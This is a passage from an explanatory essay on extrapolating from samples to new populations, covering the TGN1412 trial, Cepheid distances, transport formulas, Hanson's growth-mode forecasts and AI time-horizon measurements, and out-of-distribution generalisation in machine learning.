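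According to the later biological explanation in *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, the cytokines come mainly from effector memory T cells, which develop after an infection and react quickly to the next one. These cells keep their CD28 in humans but lose it in these monkeys, so in the monkeys the antibody could not attach to the type of cell that did the damage in people. Laboratory mice and rats would have been no better, because they live in conditions too clean for these cells to develop. This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?* points out that the reaction also requires the other end of the antibody to engage receptors, which scientists seem to have underestimated.

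A 500-fold margin would have protected the volunteers if people were ten or a hundred times as sensitive as monkeys, but not against a reaction that monkeys do not have at any dose. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that a team of 20 British researchers needed six months to reproduce the reaction in human cells, which they did by fixing the antibody to a plastic surface instead of leaving it in solution. Monkey cells did not respond even to the fixed antibody. The volunteers turned out to have received close to the dose with the greatest effect.

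The relevant difference can also be how long treatment lasts. Fialuridine, a drug against hepatitis B, had shown no sign of liver damage in animals at a hundred times the human dose. It also seemed safe for the liver in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In the next trial, severe liver damage appeared in the thirteenth week, and five patients died. Researchers later gave the drug to infected woodchucks for longer. The animals did well for eight weeks but began to sicken from the twelfth, so they were a good model for people only if the experiment lasted at least that long.

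### Two kinds of Cepheid

Researchers sometimes extrapolate without noticing because they mistake two populations for one. *Cepheids* are stars that brighten and dim at a regular interval, called their period. In 1912 the American astronomer Henrietta Leavitt reported on 25 such stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, and found that the brighter ones had longer periods. These stars are all about equally far from us, so the ones that look brighter give off more light.

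To measure distances with this relation, astronomers needed the true brightness of at least a few Cepheids. Ejnar Hertzsprung estimated it in 1913 from 13 Cepheids in our galaxy, using the fact that nearer stars appear to move faster across the sky. He then placed the Small Magellanic Cloud about 33,000 light-years away, by far the largest distance anyone had measured to an individual object.

Harlow Shapley then extended the relation to stars with periods of less than a day, which are common in globular clusters, the dense balls of stars around our galaxy. Baade (1956) describes his method in *The Period-Luminosity Relation of the Cepheids*. A few clusters also contain stars with longer periods that pulsate like Cepheids. Omega Centauri has five of them and more than a hundred of the short-period stars. Shapley assumed that the five obeyed Leavitt's relation and used it to find their true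 brightness. He then found the true brightness of the short-period stars by comparing them with the five in the same cluster. He soon applied the extended relation to 139 stars.

But the Cepheids in clusters are a different kind, about 1.5 magnitudes fainter than Leavitt's at the same period. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so 1.5 magnitudes is a factor of 100^(1.5/5), or about four.

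Shapley (1918), in *Studies Based on the Colors and Magnitudes in Stellar Clusters*, thought the likeliest source of serious error was the "unintentional inclusion of some stars that are not typical Cepheids", and he moved 35 doubtful stars to a separate list. One of them was W Virginis, and astronomers now name the fainter kind of Cepheid after it. Hertzsprung doubted that the short-period stars were as bright as Shapley believed, and Shapley replied that the curve relating period to brightness had settled the matter. But he had drawn the curve by assuming that the Cepheids in clusters were like Leavitt's, so the curve could not be evidence for that assumption.

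Larger samples did not reveal the mistake. In 1939 R. E. Wilson tested the relation on 157 Cepheids and 55 short-period stars, and found that the Cepheids needed a correction of only 0.14 ± 0.2 magnitudes and the short-period stars none. The short-period stars needed no correction because two errors had cancelled. Hertzsprung had made the true Cepheids about 1.5 magnitudes too faint, and Shapley had given that same brightness to cluster stars that really are 1.5 magnitudes fainter than true Cepheids. Wilson missed the error in the Cepheids because their motions across the sky are almost too small to measure and he had no good way to allow for the dust that dims them. Averaging more stars did not help, because every star in the sample was open to the same errors.

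The French astronomer Henri Mineur came closer in 1945. He used the same observations as Wilson but treated the dust better, and found that the two groups of stars needed different corrections. He shared the general belief that there was only one relation, so he adopted the average of the two.

The error showed up when astronomers compared galaxies. In 1931 Edwin Hubble noticed that the brightest globular clusters in the Andromeda nebula seemed about 1.5 magnitudes fainter than those in the Milky Way. Baade argued that such similar galaxies should have similar clusters, so one of the distances was probably wrong. Hubble replied that one should not "overwork the principle of uniformity", and neither could convince the other.

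In 1950 Baade began photographing Andromeda with the new 200-inch telescope at Palomar. If the accepted relation had been right, the short-period stars there would have appeared at magnitude 22.4. At that magnitude he found only the brightest stars of the old population. These outshine the short-period stars by 1.5 magnitudes, so the short-period stars had to be at about 23.9. The true Cepheids were therefore four times as bright as astronomers had thought and, because apparent brightness falls with the square of the distance, twice as far away. Every distance based on them doubled, including Hubble's figure of about a million light-years for Andromeda, while distances based on the short-period stars stayed the same.

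Lange (2004), in *Would "Direct Realism" Resolve the Classical Problem of Induction?*, argues that astronomers were entitled to generalise from so few Cepheids, before anyone knew why these stars pulsate, because they took Cepheids to be a natural kind with a single mechanism. They counted a star as a Cepheid if a smooth series of intermediate light-curve shapes connected it to the standard examples, even if its own curve had a different shape. The class ended where the series had a gap. Calling a star a Cepheid therefore already implied an expectation that some laws held for all Cepheids.

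This explains why 25 stars seemed enough, and Lange may well be right that the inference was reasonable at the time. But an expectation based on a shared name is reliable only to the extent that the stars grouped under that name are alike in the relevant respects. Shapley's own table gave some reason for doubt, since it has 45 stars with periods under a day and none between 1 and 1.5 days. This gap led Heber Curtis to speak of "two different breeds of cats". However, it separated only the short-period stars from the rest, and gave no hint that the longer-period stars were themselves of two kinds.

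### The extrapolator's circle

TeGenero's monkeys would have been a good guide if their effector memory cells had kept CD28. Someone could have checked this only by studying those cells in both monkeys and people, and they would almost have had to know how people react to the antibody to know that those cells were the thing to study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). We can extrapolate from a model to a target only if we know that the two are alike in the causes that matter, but if we knew the target's causes that well, we would not need the model.

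Demanding a perfect model doesn't solve the problem either. *Models and mechanisms* requires any account of extrapolation from animals to work even when the model and target differ in causally relevant ways.

Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model, step by step. They then compare the model and target only at the stages where a difference is likely, and assume the rest are alike. They can often compare fewer stages by choosing a late one, because any earlier difference that affects the outcome must also affect that stage.

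One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. The liver turns it into a substance that damages DNA, and mice neutralise that substance much faster than rats do. Researchers can decide which animal is the better guide to people, without testing the poison on people, by comparing how well human, rat and mouse livers neutralise the substance. Humans are closer to rats in this respect.

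This does break the circle in principle, because researchers need to know only one stage in the target, not the whole mechanism. The main objection is that they have to know which stages are likely to differ. TeGenero compared species at a stage where it expected differences, the binding of the antibody to CD28, and rightly rejected rodents as a result, but nobody suspected the stage that mattered. Comparing a later stage, the release of cytokines, could have revealed the problem without anyone knowing its cause, but only in a test that imitated the body well enough, since tests on human cells in solution had not revealed it.

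Another objection is that the late stages of the process may not have happened yet in the target. Khosrowi (2021) builds on Steel's circle and argues that some extrapolations are much harder than others. We can look for damaged DNA in the livers of people who have already eaten mouldy grain. But if a government wants to know what a job-training scheme would do in a region that has never had one, there are no late stages to examine there. It could run a small trial in the region, but then it would be measuring the effect directly and would no longer need to extrapolate.

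Process tracing also gives little help in estimating the size of an effect. Two populations may share every step of a mechanism and still differ in the size of the effect because one has a higher proportion of people who respond strongly.

### Reweighting by group

When two populations differ only in the proportions of each group they contain, we can calculate the average effect in one from the group effects measured in the other. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in young people and by 5 points in old people. In the town that ran the trial, 80% of the people are young, so the average effect is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. In a second town, only 20% are young. If the effect in each age group is the same there, the average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.

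Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write this as a *transport formula*:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

where the sum runs over the groups z. P stands for probabilities in the studied population and P\* for those in the new one. The expression do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to x, instead of recording what people chose. The formula thus takes the result for each group from the trial and the size of each group from the new population, where nobody has to run an experiment. To get the effect of the treatment, we apply the formula with and without treatment and subtract.

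The reweighting is valid only if people of the same age respond in the same way in both towns. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) states the condition exactly. Let S stand for everything that makes the two towns differ. Once we fix a person's age and treatment, S must make no further difference to the outcome:

P(y | do(x), z, s) = P(y | do(x), z).

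This assumption is easy to miss when z is a stand-in for the property that changes the effect. Suppose that property is age, but the trial recorded only whether people passed a vocabulary test. In the first town all the old people pass and none of the young do, so the effect appears to be 5 points for those who pass and 20 for those who fail. The second town has the same mix of ages, with 80% young, but its schools are better and half of its young people pass too. This means 60% of its people pass, and reweighting by test result predicts an effect of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points. The true effect is 17, as in the first town, so the original result would have been more accurate without reweighting.

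If the second town's test results differed because its people were older, the mistake would be to leave the result unadjusted. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that data without ages cannot distinguish these situations, so someone has to know why the towns differ. The weights also change if the treatment affects z, as a drug may affect cholesterol. In one such case, Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights should come from the people in the new population who take the drug.

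A diagram can record where two populations might differ. It has arrows from causes to effects, and an extra arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. If the populations differ in age, an extra arrow points to age. Leaving out an extra arrow to recovery assumes that recovery depends on its causes in the same way in both populations. If extra arrows point to every variable, we can learn nothing about the new population from the trial. Given a diagram, there is a complete procedure for deciding whether an effect can carry over.

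But the procedure cannot show that the diagram is right, and Pearl and Bareinboim accept that it is harder to know which mechanisms two populations share than to know the mechanisms of one. They still think stating such assumptions is better than listing what might go wrong. In their view, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because anyone can attack an explicit assumption.

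The formula also needs results for every group in the new population. If the trial included no old people, reweighting can't show how they would respond, and if it included only a few, the estimate is imprecise. Suppose 100 people took part, 80 young and 20 old, and results vary equally within each group. For a population that is 80% old, the reweighted average is only as precise as a simple average from about 31 people. The monkey results for TGN1412 could not be reweighted to predict the human response, because no monkeys had effector memory cells like ours.

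### How much old cases can be worth

Populations usually differ in some way that nobody can explain or adjust for. This limits how much cases from the sampled population can show about another one, however many cases there are.

Suppose a researcher has measured n people in one town and uses their average to estimate the average in another. The standard deviation between people within a town is σ. The true averages of the two towns differ by an unknown amount, which is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of τ. The error in her estimate has two parts:

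new average − sample average = (new average − old average) + (old average − sample average).

The difference between the towns has variance τ², and the sampling error has variance σ²/n. The two are independent, so the variances add up to

τ² + σ²/n.

Measuring more people in the old town reduces only σ²/n. To see what her sample is worth, we can compare it with m people from the new town, whose average would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equally good when

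m = σ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

As n grows, m approaches σ²/τ² and never exceeds it. If σ is 10 and τ is 5, the limit is 100/25 = 4:

| People measured in the old town | Equivalent number from the new town |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.98 |
| no limit | 4 |

So a researcher learns more about the new town's average by measuring five people there than by measuring a million in the old town. If she has both samples, the most accurate weighted average counts the old one as at most four extra people from the new town. The old sample therefore gets at most half the weight when she has measured four people in the new town, and at most a tenth when she has measured 36. Because its total weight is capped, the old cases can't keep adding up as the million candles did under a fixed discount per case.

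In this calculation, τ describes the difference between two towns. If instead each town's average varies independently around a common value with a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two towns has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50, and one old town is worth at most two people from the new one. Measuring five old towns thoroughly raises the maximum to 3.3, and measuring a very large number raises it to four.

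The limit depends heavily on τ. Unlimited old cases would be worth 16 new ones if τ were 2.5 instead of 5, but only one if τ were 10. Reweighting can make old evidence more valuable by reducing τ. If age differences account for three-quarters of the variance between towns, adjusting for age reduces τ² from 25 to 6.25 and raises the limit from 4 to 16.

A researcher can estimate τ from earlier populations in which someone checked an extrapolated result. As with the egg farms, two or three populations give a very poor estimate. The estimate also assumes that the new population differs from the earlier ones as those differ from each other. A researcher who estimated τ for TGN1412 from years of results for drugs that acted alike in monkeys and people would have got a small value, because those drugs did not depend on the cells in which the two species differ.

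A stated margin of error often leaves out τ. Wilson gave his result for the 157 Cepheids as accurate to about 0.2 magnitudes, which reflected the scatter among the stars. His result was off by nearly seven times that amount because of an error common to all the stars.

When the first tests on a new population may be dangerous, researchers can test one person at a time. Dosing a single volunteer would have revealed more about how people react to TGN1412 than dosing any number of monkeys. The London trial gave the infusions so close together that, according to Attarwala, the first volunteer was already ill when the sixth received his dose.

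## Forecasting from two or three precedents

Researchers can sometimes check a risky extrapolation by testing one new case, but forecasters cannot do this with an event that has not happened yet. If the event is rare, they may have only two or three precedents, which are alike mainly in how they are described. The economist Robin Hanson attempted such a forecast when he asked how fast the world economy might grow after its next great change.

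### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of *world product*, the value of everything people produce, going back to two million BC. He described this history as a series of *growth modes*, periods in which output doubles at regular intervals. The model he preferred, in a revision from 2000, has three modes. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one for comparison:

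| Mode | Doubling time | Start | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Here, the size of past speed-ups is projected onto the next one. If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". He thought the change would probably come within a century, if a faster mode is possible at all. He suggested that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

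### How far the forecast moves

Hanson also fitted a simpler model, which adds the output of the modes together. Its average error is 1.8%, against 1.7% for the first model, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. The four speed-ups in this model are 148, 267, 15 and 4 times. If the next speed-up matched one of these, today's doubling time of about 15 years would fall to five weeks, three weeks, one year or four years. So two models that fit the past about equally well can give forecasts that differ by a factor of 160.

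His published forecasts also varied. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a doubling time "between one month and four years", while Hanson (2000), in a later version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, said the evidence "weakly suggests" one measured in days. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave a range of a week to a month, based on a current doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. Those figures give three weeks to three months. A current doubling time of 6.3 years would fit his range better.

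Hanson's preferred model infers a doubling time of 6.3 years for the world economy by assuming that we are still in the middle of a slow transition and that growth will keep accelerating. Nobody has observed a doubling that fast. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output. The one that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was still incomplete after more than 20. Using the observed 15 years instead of 6.3 reduces the estimated speed-up from industry from 144 times to about 60.

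Even if we accept his preferred figures, two or three similar ratios leave more doubt than they seem to. We can count each speed-up in doublings, so that 246 times is log₂ 246 = 7.9 doublings and 144 times is 7.2. These two have an average of 7.6 and a sample standard deviation, s, of 0.55. If past and future speed-ups were independent draws from one bell curve, the 95% range for the next one would be

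average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of past cases and t allows for having estimated s from so few. It is 12.7 for two cases, 4.3 for three and 3.2 for four. For farming and industry, the range is 7.6 ± 8.5, or from −0.9 to 16.1 doublings. At the bottom of this range growth slows down, and at the top the economy doubles every 49 minutes.

| Transitions counted | Next doubling time if one of them repeats | 95% range |
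|---|---|---|
| To farming and industry | 1.3 or 2.3 weeks | 49 minutes to 12 years |
| The same, and from brain growth to hunting | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 3 days to 8 weeks |
| All four in the simpler model | 3 weeks to 4 years | 3 hours to 440 years |

Leaving out brain growth hardly changes the estimates in the middle column, but it makes the range much wider. Yet brain growth is the least comparable case. Hanson partly acknowledged this when he wrote that brain size does not translate very directly into world product.

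The ratios are also uncertain. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* calls most premodern growth data extremely unreliable, and traces one set of population estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. Hanson's series relies on the same estimates. Counts of radiocarbon dates suggest that hunter-gatherers in what is now Wyoming and Colorado doubled in number about every 1,700 years for seven thousand years. Farmers who doubled every 909 years grew only about twice as fast. The size of the speed-up therefore depends heavily on which stretch of prehistory we choose. Hanson's figure of 224,000 years is an average over two million years and includes any population crashes, so the radiocarbon estimate does not strictly contradict it.

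### Would the method have worked before?

Hanson tested his models by refitting them using only data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so this tests how well the models follow a transition that has begun, not whether they can predict a new one.

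A harder test is to give a forecaster in 1700 Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming. If she divides farming's doubling time of 909 years by the earlier speed-ups of 246 and 152 times, she gets 3.7 or 6 years for the next mode. The actual doubling time has been about 15 years, so she would be wrong by a factor of two to four, which is impressive for someone living in an economy that took nine centuries to double.

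Her forecast of the date would be much worse. Hunting lasted for 8.9 of its own doubling times, and if farming did the same, industry would arrive around AD 3200. If farming instead lasted for about 16, as brain growth did, industry would arrive around AD 9700. The success with the rate is encouraging, but it is only one success, and we are using population estimates that nobody had in 1700.

Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objects that there have been only two such transitions in human history, and asks why we should expect them to be part of a series. Ege Erdil replies that we can't assume the present growth rate will continue for ever either, so any forecast needs some model. He is right, but this doesn't make Hanson's series the best model. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that a one-off transition to modern growth fits the evidence at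 least as well as steady acceleration does. If there was only one transition, forecasters have a single precedent instead of a series.

### When past cases make good forecasts

Hanson's method is an example of the *outside view*, which means forecasting a case from how similar cases turned out. The *inside view* means forecasting it from its own details. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes experiments in which the outside view did better. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

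Even a rough count of similar cases can be useful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a textbook-writing team that expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Kahneman recalls in McKinsey Quarterly that Fox guessed 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. If Fox was thinking of ten teams, four failures would be compatible with any true failure rate from 12% to 74%. Even so, his estimate was enough to show that two years was too optimistic.

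Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, accepts such forecasts for homework and textbooks, where we draw "from the same barrel" each time. He objects that although Hanson's transitions share a sudden rise in a growth rate, brains, farms and factories grew for different reasons. He thinks the next great change will come from an AI that improves its own design, which would be yet another cause. A record of students finishing later than they predicted therefore gives us no reason to trust statistics about growth modes.

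People can also choose the class to suit the conclusion, a problem Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". This is a form of the reference class problem in which there is almost no data to limit the choice. One blogger put the arrival of such an AI in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would group it with the origin of life and the origin of human design.

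Averaging the classes does not settle the dispute. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance of a huge speed-up if Hanson's class is the right one, and no chance if the blogger's is. If she gives Hanson's class a weight of 1/10, her overall probability is 7.5%, and if she gives it 9/10, it is 67.5%. Counting more failed prophecies would not help her choose the weight.

### Many parts instead of few wholes

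Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, proposes reasoning about causes instead. He points out that engineers landed a spacecraft on the moon without any earlier landings to generalise from. They knew how each part would behave because they had seen similar parts many times. A forecaster who has only two or three precedents for the whole can likewise use thousands of observations of its parts instead.

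This works only if we know the parts and how they interact, and nobody knows a self-improving AI that well. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on a blog in November 2008, Yudkowsky claimed only a *weak inside view*, which gives rough conclusions without numbers. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Human engineers have produced that trend, so he expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster did the engineering, but he would not say by how much.

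Hanson replied that every forecast uses *abstractions*, descriptions that keep some features of a thing and ignore others, and that they should be judged by whether they suit the purpose. We need a hammer's weight and length to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. He thought farming and industry might likewise be a good guide to machine minds where growth is concerned, however much they differ in other ways. He also preferred ideas from the economics of growth because many researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky's ideas about "optimization" were his own and not "proven over a history of applications to diverse events".

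In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that Hanson had nearly assumed his conclusion by using one word, "singularity", for all of these changes, past and future. The word already leads people to expect the same of each.

Hanson's point about testing is good, but it also counts against his own forecast. Economists have tested their theories of growth mainly on modern economies. They have not tested the claim that successive growth modes have similar speed-ups, and Hanson wrote in his paper that, as far as he knew, nobody had formally modelled long-term history as a sequence of such modes before. Yudkowsky's method has no better record. He said he could not think of a historical case in which a weak inside view and an extrapolated trend had disagreed and the outcome had shown which was right. A reader of *the weak inside view* suggested some cases from computing, where people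 who planned for faster or slower progress than Moore's law had failed. Another reader complained that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong.

The choice of method made a large difference to the forecast. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

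### A measurement that rests on five tasks

A forecaster can have too few cases even when everyone agrees which cases are comparable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a length of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

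Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. If a model succeeds at three tasks out of five, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 15% to 95%, even if the tasks are independent. The other 223 tasks show that the model does well on shorter work, but not where beyond 16 hours it starts to fail, so METR has to estimate that point from the shape of its curve.

METR therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Saying "at least" 16 hours was better than giving a single number, but 16 is not a 95% lower bound, because the interval extends well below it. In June METR published figures for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said those were not robust either. METR needs more long tasks, just as the egg buyer needed more farms, and adding short ones would not help much.

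### What a forecaster can still claim

One precedent is enough to show that something is possible. The Industrial Revolution cut the doubling time of the world economy from centuries to about 15 years, so growth rates can change that much. We can conclude this without identifying a series of growth modes or estimating how fast hunter economies grew.

A range is also a real forecast if it includes doubt about the class as well as the spread of the cases. In the 2008 debate Hanson gave a 1/4 to 1/2 probability that his series would not continue roughly as it had. Laplace's rule gives 1/4 for an exception after two favourable cases, so he was at least as cautious as someone who knew only that the pattern had held twice. Stating that doubt is much more reasonable than quoting "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" as if it were a margin of error.

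Precedents can also tell us what to investigate. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson asked what could make the whole economy grow a hundred times faster. He ruled out improvements to any one small industry, since even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than 10% of the American economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a machine that could replace most human labour might be enough. Researchers can study whether machines are taking over that work, and how quickly people can build more of them, without deciding whether farming was a precedent. They may not want to wait for the growth figures, because Hanson calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change.

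## How many examples and environments a learning system needs

A forecaster may have only two or three precedents, but a program that learns to read handwriting can have tens of thousands of examples. Its developers give it *training data*, such as pictures of digits, each labelled with the right answer, and adjust it until most of its answers are right. They then measure its accuracy on *test data*, pictures they did not use in training.

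The usual guarantees about test accuracy assume that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same *distribution*, meaning that any given kind of example is as likely to appear in one set as in the other. The car dealer's formula relied on this assumption too, so inspecting a million cars from her own stock would not have made its guarantee apply to another dealer's cars.

The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution has been called "the big lie in machine learning", a description that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) repeat in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that developers often make the assumption true by shuffling their data. For example, the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, but its compilers mixed them so that the training and test sets would be similar.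 This removed the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

Developers often want to use a program on data from a source it was not trained on. For example, they may train a diagnostic system on X-rays from three hospitals and sell it to a fourth. Each hospital is an *environment*, a source of data with its own distribution. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* is how well the system performs on data drawn differently from its training data. Systems often generalise poorly because they rely on a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not everywhere. If most photographs of cows show green fields and most photographs of camels show sand, a program that relies on the background can score well on those photographs but mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

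### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small task in which they knew which feature was spurious. They gave each handwritten digit a label, "low" for 0 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 9, then switched a random quarter of the labels. Anyone who judges by the shape of the digit is therefore right 75% of the time at best. They also coloured each digit red or green to match its label, but with a different reliability in each environment:

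| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by colour | 80% right | 90% right | 10% right |
| Judge by shape | 75% right | 75% right | 75% right |

Ordinary training, which researchers call *empirical risk minimisation*, looks for the rule with the lowest average error on all the training examples. If the two environments are the same size, the colour rule is right for 85% of the training pictures and the shape rule for 75%, so training selects the colour rule. Using both features is no more accurate than using colour alone, because colour is right more often when the two disagree. Colour is right and shape wrong for 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the pictures, while shape is right and colour wrong for only 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. Adding a million more pictures from the same two environments would leave these percentages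 about the same.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained neural networks on this task by ordinary training and by their own method, *invariant risk minimisation*. They also trained a network on grey versions of the pictures:

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

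No rule based on shape and colour can be right more than 85% of the time on new pictures from the training environments, so the first network must also have memorised some of its training pictures.

The more reliable the spurious feature is in training, the worse the test result can be. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar task in which colour agrees with the label in 98% of the training examples but only 2% of the test examples. Ordinary training reached about 99% accuracy in training and 14% in the test, while a rule based on shape stayed near 85% in both. The effect is milder in real photographs. Strengthening the link between trucks and the colour white from 0.75 to 0.9 raised measured accuracy on trucks by 4.2% but lowered the score on an unbiased test by 21%, according to *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection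 via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025).

### What comparing environments reveals

Averaging over the two training environments hides that colour is more reliable in one than in the other. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each picture to two values, one for shape and one for colour, which makes the comparison easy to work out.

We can write the label, shape and colour each as +1 or −1. To predict the label from colour alone with the smallest squared error, we should multiply the colour by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first environment and by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second. For shape, the best multiplier is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments, so only the multiplier for colour changes between them.

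Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same rule is best in every environment. Its practical version gives each rule f a score, where lower is better, by adding up over the training environments

(error of f) + c × (slope)².

The slope is how fast the error changes if we scale all of f's predictions up or down slightly. If f is the best it can be in that environment, the slope is zero. The constant c sets how heavily we penalise a rule for instability.

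If we multiply colour by 0.7 as a compromise, the squared errors in the two environments add up to 1.02, compared with 1.5 for the shape rule. But the predictions are too strong for the first environment and too weak for the second, with slopes of +0.14 and −0.14, whose squares add up to about 0.039. The shape rule has no slope in either environment, so it beats this colour rule once c is above about 12. Among rules that add a multiple of shape to a multiple of colour, only the shape rule and the useless rule that always predicts zero have no slope in either environment.

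Detecting the difference between the environments here takes enough examples from each. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) used 30,000 pictures from each, so the gap between 80% and 90% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 20 pictures from each, the standard error would be 11 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

But if colour had been 85% reliable in both training environments, it would have looked as stable as shape, however many pictures there were. The comparison can reveal a spurious feature only if that feature's reliability varies across the training environments.

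### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do when it moves from a *source* distribution, which supplied the training data, to a *target* distribution. For every rule h in the class of rules that the program can learn,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ.

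The *source error* is how often h is wrong on data like the training data, which test data from the same source can show.

The *distance* d measures how differently the rules in the class behave on the two distributions. Any two rules disagree with each other on some fraction of cases in the source and some fraction in the target. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of rules.

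The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best shared rule, which is the rule in the class with the smallest sum of source and target errors.

One of their examples is a spam filter that moves to a new user. Suppose the filter is wrong on 3% of the old users' messages, and the rate at which any two rules disagree differs by at most 5 percentage points between the old users' messages and the new user's. Suppose also that the best single rule for both sets of messages is wrong on 1% of the old users' and 2% of the new user's. The filter is then wrong on at most 3 + 5 + (1 + 2) = 11% of the new user's messages.

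The proof compares the filter with the best shared rule. On the new user's messages, the filter can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong (2%) or where the two disagree. On the old messages, they disagree at most 3 + 1 = 4% of the time, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. On the new messages, they can disagree at most 5 percentage points more often, or 9% of the time. The filter is therefore wrong on at most 9 + 2 = 11% of the new messages.

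We can estimate the distance without labels for the target examples, because we can check whether two rules disagree about a message without knowing if it is spam. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and the better it does, the larger the estimated distance. Estimating the distance from samples adds some error to the bound, but this error shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.

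Estimating λ does require labelled target data, because it includes an error on the target. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues call λ unknown and leave it out of their calculations, arguing that for many tasks some rule works well on both the source and the target. That is often a reasonable assumption, as with spam, which people mostly agree on how to identify. But it is a belief about the subject that the training data cannot confirm.

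The bound is little help with the coloured digits. The colour and shape rules disagree on 32.5% of the training pictures and 70% of the test pictures, so d/2 is 37.5%. The best shared rule is shape, with an error of 25% on each set, so λ is 50%. The bound is then 112.5% for the shape rule and 102.5% for the colour rule. Both are above 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. It is also lower for the colour rule, which does worse on the test pictures. Since d/2 and λ are the same for every rule in the class, the rule with the lowest training error always has the lowest bound.

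Blitzer and colleagues also studied the case where a few labelled examples from the target are available. The task was to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. With DVD reviews as the source and clothing reviews as the target, their approximate formula implies that anyone with more than 3,130 labelled clothing reviews should ignore the DVD reviews, even if the supply of DVD reviews is infinite. The threshold rises to about 14,200 when the source is kitchen appliance reviews, which are closer to clothing reviews on the researchers' measure of distance. Both figures depend on a constant that the researchers chose, so they are only illustrations.

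### When no amount of data is enough

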